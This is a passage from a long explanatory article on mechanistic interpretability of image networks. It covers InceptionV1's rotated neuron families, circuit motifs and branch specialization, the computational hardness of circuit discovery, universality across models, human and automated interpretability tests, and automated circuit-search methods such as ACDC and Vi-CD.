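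Finding the families also took the group a lot of time, because they had to go through neurons to do it. The copies are not exact either. Some families are missing a rotated neuron, and one member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that treating such a family as symmetric could leave gaps in the explanation. The template covers what the copies share, so anything specific to one neuron ends up in the long tail.

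A network's designers could make the symmetry exact. The group tried this by training a model, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. The model learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors in mixed3b, which was a good test of whether the researchers had understood those families. Its accuracy was abysmal, but they had not tried to tune it. They hoped that a better design might make early vision ten times simpler to understand. Like training a network to mix its features less, such a design would help only with future networks.

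### Dogs that face left and right

The group borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology, where it means a pattern of connections that recurs in many networks of genes or cells. Two of the motifs are equivariance and the union over cases. The best example of a union over cases is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers.

Across three of its layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing ones. The pathways inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the difference between them. The network then combines them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The weights fit this account. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. In the final step, the areas where left-facing and right-facing heads activate the combined neurons extend from the centre in opposite directions,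 so that both snouts end up at the same point.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced a circuit this elaborate, because a network could detect dog heads in any pose by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in roughly the same place, however they are arranged. They also note that various parts of heads influence the later detectors directly rather than through the left and right pathways. The account of the two pathways is therefore correct, but it doesn't fully explain the neurons at the end of them.

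Chris Olah and his colleagues thought that motifs, the patterns that recur across circuits, might eventually matter more than individual circuits. A researcher who has seen one union over cases will recognise the next one faster and know to look for two groups of inputs that inhibit each other. But the cases and weights differ each time, and both cases still have to be explained unless they happen to be mirror images. Equivariance saves more work, because a researcher who understands one neuron in a family can skip most of the others. Olah told 80,000 Hours that unions had not helped the group a huge amount, and that equivariance had been the most useful motif.

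### Branches

The parallel branches of an Inception module, each with its own window size, cannot exchange information. *Branch Specialization* reports that related neurons gather in the same branch. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, yet it contains all 30 curve-related neurons, including those for circles and spirals. The probability of this happening at random is less than one in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour are among the 32 in the 5×5 branch.

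The researchers suspect a feedback loop during training. The second half of a branch can use only what the first half provides, so once a few curve-related features form in the first half, more curve-related features become useful in the second. The size of the window might also contribute, since curves are large. But mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curves.

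The same division appears in networks without branches. When the researchers analysed the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of these networks, the largest pattern they found separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and it split in both ways.

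This kind of structure could in principle reduce the counts in a way that symmetry cannot. If a network consisted of k separate parts of equal size, the number of pairs would fall by a factor of k, but the number of paths through L layers would fall by a factor of kᴸ⁻¹. Four separate parts over five layers would cut the paths 256-fold, and the saving would grow with depth. In InceptionV1, however, the branches join again at the end of every module, and each branch of the next module takes input from all of them, so none of the 188,416 pairs goes away. Someone interested only in curves can concentrate on 96 of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, which reduces the pairs with mixed3a from 122,880 to 24,576, but a curve neuron may still draw on any of the 256 neurons in mixed3a.

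The saving would be greater if each speciality stayed in the same kind of branch from layer to layer. The original researchers could hardly tell whether this happened in the middle of the network. They thought the 5×5 branch of mixed4a dealt with complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had not fully classified that layer's features and so could not count them. In 2025 Bozoukov trained autoencoders on whole layers and found features that support the guess about mixed4a. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5×5 branches tend to represent animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they tend to represent particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d draw heavily on the 1×1 branch.

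Bozoukov takes this as evidence that specialities persist across layers, but the features are only partly in the branches. For animal parts in mixed4d, the 5×5 branch accounts for about 40 to 60 per cent of a feature's norm, which is the length of its direction. If the figure is the length of the part inside the branch divided by the whole length, the branches' shares add up to more than 100 per cent, and a random direction would already score about 35 per cent. A score of 40 per cent would be a strong concentration if the shares added up to 100, because the branch has only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, or 12 per cent. In either case, a large part of each feature lies outside the branch, and anyone who analysed the branch alone would miss it. The study gives examples and not a full classification, so it does not show what fraction of features follow the pattern.

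### How hard it is to find a circuit

Symmetry, motifs and branches help a person decide where to look. A computer could instead search for the right circuit directly, but complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, puts limits on any such search. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, start with the problem of finding a sufficient circuit, which is a set of at most u neurons, for a given number u, that produces the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The circuit is local if it has to match the network on one given input, and global if it has to match on every possible input.

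Both versions are NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe and nobody has settled. One of the proofs uses the clique problem, a standard hard problem that asks whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. For any graph, Adolfi and colleagues construct a four-layer network with one neuron for each point, one for each line and two more. They set its weights so that it has a sufficient circuit of

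k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k points. For k = 4 this is 12 neurons: six for lines, four for points and the extra two. In effect, the circuit needs six lines but can afford only four points, so the six lines have to run among the same four points. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore be a fast way to find cliques.

Fully connected networks have no sliding windows, and every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. A convolutional network whose input is a single pixel works the same way, so a method that worked on every convolutional network would also work on fully connected ones.

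Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend the analysis to other things a researcher might want:

| Request | For one known input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
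| Whether removing up to k neurons from a given set can change the output | Hard, but manageable for a small set | Hard, but manageable for a small set and few input neurons |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that fire for one set of examples and not for another | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete problems are hard to solve, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. To check a circuit on one input, it only has to run the circuit and compare its output with the full network's. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a solution means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests on a set of examples sometimes fail on other inputs. Similarly, testing a neuron on a sample of photographs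 can't establish what it never does.

Finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers and small weights and the circuit is small, assuming the widely held conjecture that FPT differs from W[1]. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so there is no easy way to learn whether a search is likely to find one.

Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and methods that can come within any chosen percentage of its size, given more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of method that use chance or tolerate occasional failures. These results alone don't exclude a guarantee such as "at most ten times the smallest size", though a circuit ten times too large would be a poor explanation.

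The last two rows of the table are encouraging. The last row covers finding neurons that respond to wheels and not to windows, given examples of both, which is easy for a computer and resembles the work of labelling neurons. The row above it describes what the researchers call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may also contain any number that are not.

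*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much these definitions can differ. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing the first part breaks it, even though the sixth does nothing. The first three parts form a locally minimal circuit because removing any one of them changes the result, although removing the second and third together leaves it correct. The second and fourth parts form a subset-minimal circuit, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ is x₂ and no smaller selection from those two works. The smallest circuit is the first part alone.

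Stronger guarantees require more checks. In a network with m parts, the number of checks Hadad and colleagues need grows with log m to find a quasi-minimal circuit and with m² to guarantee a locally minimal one. For the 188,416 connections of early vision, that means about 18 checks for the first and about 35 billion for the second. Each check can also be slow if it has to cover a continuous range of inputs rather than a few examples.

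The toy network also shows why the smallest circuit may be the wrong thing to look for. The first part alone reproduces the output, and so do the second and fourth together, though these two circuits share no parts. Someone who found only the first part would have a short and faithful explanation, but would wrongly predict that damaging the second part has no effect. Predicting what happens when any part changes requires knowing about all five that contribute, including the four that normally cancel out.

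### Whether trained networks are the worst case

These proofs concern the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and the clique network was not trained on photographs. Training might produce only networks whose circuits are easy to find. Similarly, the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, but software solves many practical cases reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability problems to use this software, but that does not work for the global version of the sufficient circuit problem.

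They accept that trained networks may have a helpful internal structure but think the evidence so far points the other way. Existing search methods often disagree, and many of the circuits they find are not faithful to the network. This shows that the problem is hard for current methods, but it is weaker evidence that the networks lack helpful structure, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

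InceptionV1 provides some counterevidence, because its rotated families and specialised branches are the sort of structure that makes a search easier, and nobody designed the families. But the strongest examples come from the first five layers, and such structure seems to become less common after that. Adolfi and colleagues recommend describing any such structure precisely so that search methods can use it. The group studying InceptionV1 had already started doing this by hand for early vision.

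The results describe how the work grows across all networks as their size increases, so they also don't show that any one network of fixed size, such as InceptionV1, is beyond analysis. The group didn't need the smallest circuit for every behaviour either. Its explanation of the car detector is useful even if a smaller set of neurons would do the same job. The proofs matter more for claims about everything a network might do, such as that no other route leads to the same output. The proofs apply to people as well as software, because Adolfi and colleagues define each problem by what has to be found, whatever method is used to find it.

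## Whether the findings carried over to other and larger networks

All these costs are for a single network, and companies keep replacing their networks with new ones. If the same features and circuits form in each new network, researchers only have to explain them once. If they don't, the work starts again each time. Suppose one network takes C researcher-years to explain, and a share s of the explanation also holds for every other network. Explaining k networks of the same size then takes this many researcher-years:

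C × (1 + (k − 1)(1 − s))

At three months per family, analyzing InceptionV1 would take about 145 researcher-years. Analyzing ten such networks would take 1,450 researcher-years if no findings from the first carried over to the others, but about 275 if nine tenths did.

Olah and colleagues use "universality" for the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If the strongest form of the claim holds, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it to look up most of the features in a new network. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few networks that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

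### Curves in four networks

The group offered pictures of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) as evidence that features beyond the first layer recur across networks. It had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of scenes and buildings.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features are typical or exceptional. Earlier research had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not think correlation was enough to show that two neurons detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. They wanted researchers to characterise several features carefully, find them in many models,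 and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them.

In 2021, Olah made a stronger claim to 80,000 Hours: that the same circuits form as well as the same features, with the same weights connecting the same neurons. He found this the most remarkable part. But the planned article comparing curve detectors across models had not appeared, so there was little published evidence for the claim. Recognising a familiar feature in a new network saves a researcher only the time it takes to label it, which was the quick part of the curve project. The months of work on the weights would have to be repeated unless the weights were also the same.

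Olah also said that networks differ more in their later layers. Networks trained on Places have neurons for the angle from which a building is seen, and lack the many dog and cat features of ImageNet networks. Early vision contains 1,056 of the 5,808 neurons in InceptionV1's main layers, or 18 per cent. If the findings for all of early vision carried over and no others did, analysing ten networks would still take about 1,200 researcher-years.

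### Shared features in newer models

An individual neuron in one network has no obvious counterpart in another, so comparing many models requires a common description. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions and scores each dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other models. The models share a set of interpretable dimensions, while other dimensions are specific to particular models. Fifty dimensions are a coarse summary of a network with thousands of neurons, so the shared dimensions are better evidence that networks organise objects in similar ways than that they contain the same detectors.

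Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for individual features. They trained one autoencoder on the final layers of three networks: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, which learned from images with captions; and a classifier trained on ImageNet. At each step, the program picks one network i at random, turns its activity Aᵢ into a short list of active features Z, and uses that list to rebuild the activity of all three. Training minimises

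Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Z Dⱼ‖

where Dⱼ contains the directions of the features in network j. An entry in the list is most useful if it helps to rebuild several networks, which pushes the autoencoder towards features they share.

The experiment found shared features, including ones for colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. More widely shared features tended to be more important, so a catalogue of common features would cover much of what matters. But the method looks for shared features, so finding some is unsurprising, and DINOv2 also had features that the other two networks lacked. The experiment also did not compare circuits. All three networks are vision transformers, which don't build their features from layers of small sliding windows, so their curve features cannot use the same grids of weights as those in InceptionV1.

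### Neurons that can read

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into categories. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes its neurons. Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP's early layers contain many of the features the group knew from other vision models, which he took as further evidence for universality. Near the end of the network, however, the researchers found neurons unlike any they had seen before.

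These neurons respond to a subject in almost any form. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Another fires for the colour yellow, the word "yellow", and words for yellow things, such as "lemon" and "banana". A mental health neuron responds to anxious faces, the word "depression" and the names of medicines. About 5 per cent of the neurons in the last layer concern geography, including one for the northern hemisphere that fires for coniferous forests, deer and bears. Olah thinks the geography neurons form because the place in a photograph affects what people write about it. He said he would never have guessed that geography would take up so much of the network.

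People could still describe the neurons in CLIP's later layers, and researchers used those descriptions to predict correctly that written words could mislead the model. When they stuck a note saying "iPod" on an apple, the model identified it as an iPod. So the method carried over to these layers, but the catalogue of features from InceptionV1 was little help there.

CLIP also makes it harder to tell which neurons are polysemantic. One neuron fires for alarm clocks, pancakes and early times of day. Someone who had not thought of "morning" could easily conclude that it responds to several unrelated things. The group had argued that neuron 4e:55 has no single meaning because the pictures of it are varied, but the same argument would wrongly imply that the morning neuron has no single meaning either.

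### The hope that better models are clearer

Larger networks have more features to study, but Olah told 80,000 Hours that features often become "crisper" as models improve. A weak model might mix several things together because it has too few neurons or can't compute the right abstraction. If he was right, each feature would take less time to explain in a better model, which would partly offset the larger number of features.

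The most rigorous evidence he knew of came from Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to dodge enemies and saws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels each network saw. They trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged which features were interpretable, without being told the number. They looked at whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. Averaging their judgements gives:

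| Levels used in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise a few levels but has to recognise objects to cope with many, though they call this idea "highly unproven". Their judgements of which features were interpretable were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

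The experiment varied the training data but not the size of the network, so it supports only part of what Olah expected. It also showed that the group's tools do not always work on other networks. Feature visualisation, which had worked well on InceptionV1, produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network. Hilton and colleagues had to use patches of real game images instead.

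### Nine models and 130,000 answers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find the units of newer models easier to understand. They reused Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two new photographs activates a unit more. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least.

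The nine models ranged in size from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included wider and deeper convolutional networks, a vision transformer, two CLIP-style models trained on 400 million captioned images, and one model trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

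No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80 per cent on every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet. With feature visualisations, scores seemed to be lower for more accurate models. That comparison may favour GoogLeNet, since researchers had developed the technique mostly on that network, but the results with photographs don't have this problem.

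Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs again came from opposite extremes of a unit's activity. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activity. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as the references, and almost to chance with feature visualisations. People could recognise what activates a unit most, but had a poor idea of how it responds to less extreme images.

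### The same test without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet this way would have cost around $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph q, it calculates

Δ(q) = similarity to the strongly activating images − similarity to the weakly activating ones

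and chooses the photograph with the larger Δ. The unit's score reflects how clearly this picks the right photograph over 20 trials. Across the original models, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow.

The researchers then rated the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units were about equally clear in most models, and much of the difference between models came from how many units were nearly impossible to interpret. Wider layers scored higher, which fits Olah's reasoning that features share neurons less when a layer has more of them.

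So Olah's expectation fails as a general rule for single units, but a high score does not mean anyone can explain the network. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier and scored it during training, its score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the photographs, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. A high score means the photographs that most activate a unit look alike. The score does not measure whether anyone can describe the unit, trace its weights or predict what the network will do with its output.

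It also tests only single units, so it would miss clear features that lie along other directions. Newer models could have more such features. In a first attempt, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored features from sparse autoencoders and found no systematic difference from the original units.

### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the test that asks people to choose between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what it detects. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. ResNet-50 scored higher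 than the transformer in the 2023 results, at 83 per cent against 80, but it scores lower when each result is measured from its new baseline.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests without this shortcut. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active, with scores scaled so that chance is 50. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and a program measures how closely different people's descriptions agree and how well they match the images. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers, which removes the objection about single neurons. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people:

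| Model | Learned from | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which companies train on very large collections of images for use in many tasks. All of them scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores in both columns, so first impressions can mislead.

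Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and accuracy, but with only six models they could easily have missed a moderate one. The two classifiers are some evidence for Olah's view, since the larger ViT-B beat ViT-S in both columns, but they are only one pair. A better predictor was how tightly a model's features concentrate on small areas of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored almost nine points more than DINOv2 on the pointing test. That test naturally favours local features, but the written descriptions showed the same pattern.

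*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a partial exception, using computed measures of how clear a model's components are. Among convolutional networks, the smaller and less accurate ones were usually less clear, as Olah would have expected, but vision transformers also tended to score low. Features may therefore become clearer as one type of network improves, then less clear when researchers switch to another type. The paper also found that a training penalty for dense activity improved interpretability overall, so developers can influence clarity, but they can't rely on better performance to produce it.

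### Why language models pack in more features

By 2023, Olah thought that language models have much more superposition than vision models. One reason is that their features are rarer. A single image contains many vertical edges, and a curve detector that fires 11 per cent of the time would fire at about 86 of the 784 positions in a typical photograph. Olah's example of something a language model might store was his own name, which he guessed comes up once in 100 million or a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), though he suspected it was rarer still. A researcher might have to search 100 million tokens to find one example.

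A layer can also pack rare features together with less interference. In a layer that stores 10,000 features, about 100 are present at once if each occurs 1 per cent of the time. If each occurs once in a million tokens, about 99 per cent of tokens contain none of them.

The other reason is that a language model can use far more features. Olah imagines ranking every feature a model could learn by how much it would reduce the model's errors. The more slowly this usefulness falls along the list, the more features are worth storing. Suppose a feature is worth storing if it is at least a ten-thousandth as useful as the best one. Then 100 features qualify if usefulness falls in proportion to 1/i², where i is a feature's place in the list, and 10,000 qualify if it falls in proportion to 1/i. Olah thinks usefulness falls much more slowly and over a much longer list for a language model than for an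 ImageNet classifier, because people write about many more things than the classifier has to tell apart.

In his experience, a clean neuron in a language model is not much harder to recognise than one in a vision model. A researcher can also edit the text and watch the neuron's activity change. But the clean neurons he had seen mostly represented very common things, such as the phrase "would not".

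Language models also have parts that InceptionV1 lacks. They are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive. A neuron can therefore affect any later layer directly. With twelve layers of equal width, there are six times as many pairs of neurons to consider as there would be if each layer connected only to the next. Transformers also have attention heads, which move information between words, and the findings about curves and dog heads don't explain how these work.

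The specialised groups of neurons found in early vision layers did not appear in language models either. Olah suspects that superposition hides them by overlapping unrelated computations, and he hopes they will reappear once researchers can separate the features.

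## What automated methods removed and what they left

In the curve project, software displayed the pictures and the weights, and people did almost everything else. Software can now attempt the rest, from guessing what a neuron detects to explaining how its connections produce the result, but its success is very uneven. Much of the evidence comes from language models, because many of the researchers moved on to studying them.

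### Naming neurons and features

The first automatic labellers matched neurons to a fixed list of concepts. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), Network Dissection relied on images in which people had labelled every pixel. A later system, MILAN, wrote free-form descriptions but first needed training on neurons that people had already described. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaced human labels with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that methods built on CLIP still depend on a vocabulary chosen in advance and struggle with concepts too subtle for CLIP. High-low frequency detectors would have been hard for such methods to label because they had no name until someone found them.

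A language model can label a feature without choosing from a fixed list. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this approach for sparse autoencoder features from DINO, an image network, on photographs of birds. One model captions each small patch of a photograph. A language model then takes the captions and the feature's activation on each patch, scaled from 0 to 10, and proposes a label for what the feature detects. To check the label, a language model uses it to predict the activations.

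One prompt lists a patch of grass with an activation of 5 and a patch of cloudy sky with an activation of 6. The two patches might share a faint texture, or both might lie just beside a bird. The captions mention neither, so a labeller that reads only captions cannot detect either pattern. The same language model also does the labelling and the checking in this example, so it could repeat its own misreading and still score well.

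A labeller that runs experiments does not have to rely on captions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a model that handles text and images a set of tools much like the OpenAI group's. The agent, MAIA, can find the dataset images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and summarise the results. It works in a loop, proposing a description from the strongest images, making images to test it, and revising it based on the activations. For the curve detector whose strongest photographs showed clocks, an agent like this could generate a square clock and a round plate and compare the neuron's responses.

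MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both for neurons in trained networks and for artificial neurons built to have a known description. But experts can be wrong too. FIND, a 2023 benchmark, tests agents on how well they describe functions whose behaviour is already known. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, the agents beat earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

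Sometimes an agent produces no answer. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA on late layers of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the agent returned no description for about 10 neurons in the first and 20 in the second, and had to be rerun on them. The paper also tried openly available models in place of GPT-4o, but these wrote code that would not run and lost track of the images. Newer models probably fail less often.

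Kim and colleagues still labelled about 6,600 features by hand, because they consider automatic labelling much harder for images than for text. In a blind comparison that included 16 people from outside the field, sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some features there represent the gap between two objects, or a vanishing point, and people needed considerable effort to recognise them. A program that labels a feature from its most obvious content would probably mislabel many of these.

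### Choosing the connections that matter

The OpenAI group chose connections mostly by the size of their weights, a method that can miss many small weights that act together. Activation patching measures a connection's effect instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. For an image classifier, the first run might use a photograph of a car, and the second the same photograph with the car painted out. The third uses the original photograph again, but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the second run. If the score for "car" falls, that component carried information the network needed. To test a single connection, the researcher changes only what one component receives from another.

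*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned this into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the connection permanently.

Suppose a tiny network scores photographs for "car" like this:

car = W + max(A, B) + 0.1S

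W detects windows, A and B both detect wheels, and S detects shiny surfaces. All four equal 1 for the original photograph and 0 once the car is gone, so the score falls from 2.1 to 0. With a threshold of 0.2, the loop runs as follows:

| Connection tested | Score after patching | Drop from 2.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny surfaces (S) | 2.0 | 0.1 | Removed |
| Wheels (A) | 2.0 | 0.1 | Removed |
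| Wheels (B) | 1.0 | 1.1 | Kept |
| Windows (W) | 1.0 | 1.1 | Kept |

In a deeper network, the algorithm would now test the connections that feed B and W. The circuit so far has a score of 2.0. A common way to express its faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(G) is the score of the full network, m(C) the score of the circuit, and m(∅) the score with every connection patched. Here that is 2.0 / 2.1, or 95 per cent.

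If the algorithm had tested B before A, it would have removed B and kept A, and the circuit would have been equally faithful. Neither circuit shows that the network has two wheel detectors. Someone who found the circuit with B and then disabled B in the full network would be surprised to see the score stay at 2.1.

Automation still saves a great deal of labour. If each test took one second, testing all 188,416 connections in early vision for one behaviour would take about 52 hours of machine time. ACDC can be this fast even though finding the smallest circuit is provably hard, because it doesn't guarantee that its circuit is the smallest. On language models, it recovered most of a circuit that people had found by hand.

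People still have to choose the behaviour, the examples, the altered copies and the threshold, and these choices affect the resulting circuit. When Makou and colleagues moved to the next threshold up or down from the one they had selected, the circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three.

### Circuits in image models

Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues brought automatic circuit search to image models. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), their method starts from a few example images of a concept. It scores the connections between neurons in different layers by multiplying activations by gradients, which measure how much a small change in one neuron would affect another. It produces one circuit for whatever the examples have in common, so it may merge concepts that a researcher would want to keep apart. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) reports that Rajaram and colleagues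 also showed that editing such circuits could change the network's predictions and make it more robust.

To find the circuit behind a single decision, Suhail and colleagues first find a small part of the photograph that is enough for the network to give the same answer, then keep the most active channels in each layer. They score each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the activity of the earlier channel. This is close to the OpenAI group's list of strongest connections, but it ignores inactive neurons. In one example, a network recognised a dog from about 5 per cent of the pixels. Its confidence was 0.53, compared with 0.26 for the whole photograph, so the reduced picture preserved the network's answer but not its level of confidence.

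Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted the ACDC loop to vision transformers and called the result Vi-CD. They tested it on ViT-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Here the attention heads move information between patches of the image instead of words, and feed-forward blocks process each patch separately. Because every component adds its output r to the running total, single connections are easy to patch. The input to a component is

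input = Σ r(original image) over kept connections + Σ r(altered image) over removed connections

For each category, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly and paired each with a copy in which software had cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. Because the background is nearly the same in both images, connections that carry only background make little difference and drop out.

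Vi-CD simplified the network by treating the inputs to all attention heads in a layer as one, which leaves about 2,000 possible connections in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For ViT-B, fewer than 10 per cent of these (about 200 at most) were enough for near-perfect accuracy on a category. Faster methods estimate a connection's importance from gradients instead of patching it, and the best of them needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP.

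A person can look through two hundred connections, but each one joins whole components. A feed-forward block in ViT-B contains 3,072 neurons, and their combined output counts as one. A connection in Vi-CD therefore shows only that something in one block matters to another, whereas the OpenAI group could see the arrangement of windows above wheels in a grid of 25 weights.

A high accuracy score is also easier to get than it seems, because the score uses only photographs of the category in question. A "circuit" that called every photograph a zebra would score 100 per cent on zebras. Better evidence comes from an experiment that used circuits to change the network's behaviour. The researchers found the connections that let written words mislead OpenCLIP, as the iPod note on the apple misled the original CLIP, and suppressed the signal there. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from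 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on normal photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Defending against text around the edge of the picture reduced accuracy more, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect, so the search had found connections specific to the attack.

### Features in place of neurons

Kim and colleagues traced circuits through sparse features instead of whole components. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer of three vision transformers: a classifier (ViT), DINOv2 and CLIP. They used the features as the parts of a simpler network, which they call a residual replacement model. This model also includes an error term for what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, so not every part of it can be interpreted.

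To estimate how much feature u affects the output m through a later feature d, they calculate

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where u₀ is the feature's median activation. The first factor is how strongly the output depends on d, the second is how strongly d depends on u, and the third is how far u is from its usual value. The program selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest connections to those, and so on back to the image. It averages each feature over all the patches, which keeps the circuit small enough to read and reduces the calculation to a few seconds per photograph.

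Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness with the formula above, using the score for the correct category on 1,500 photographs and averaging over circuits of different sizes:

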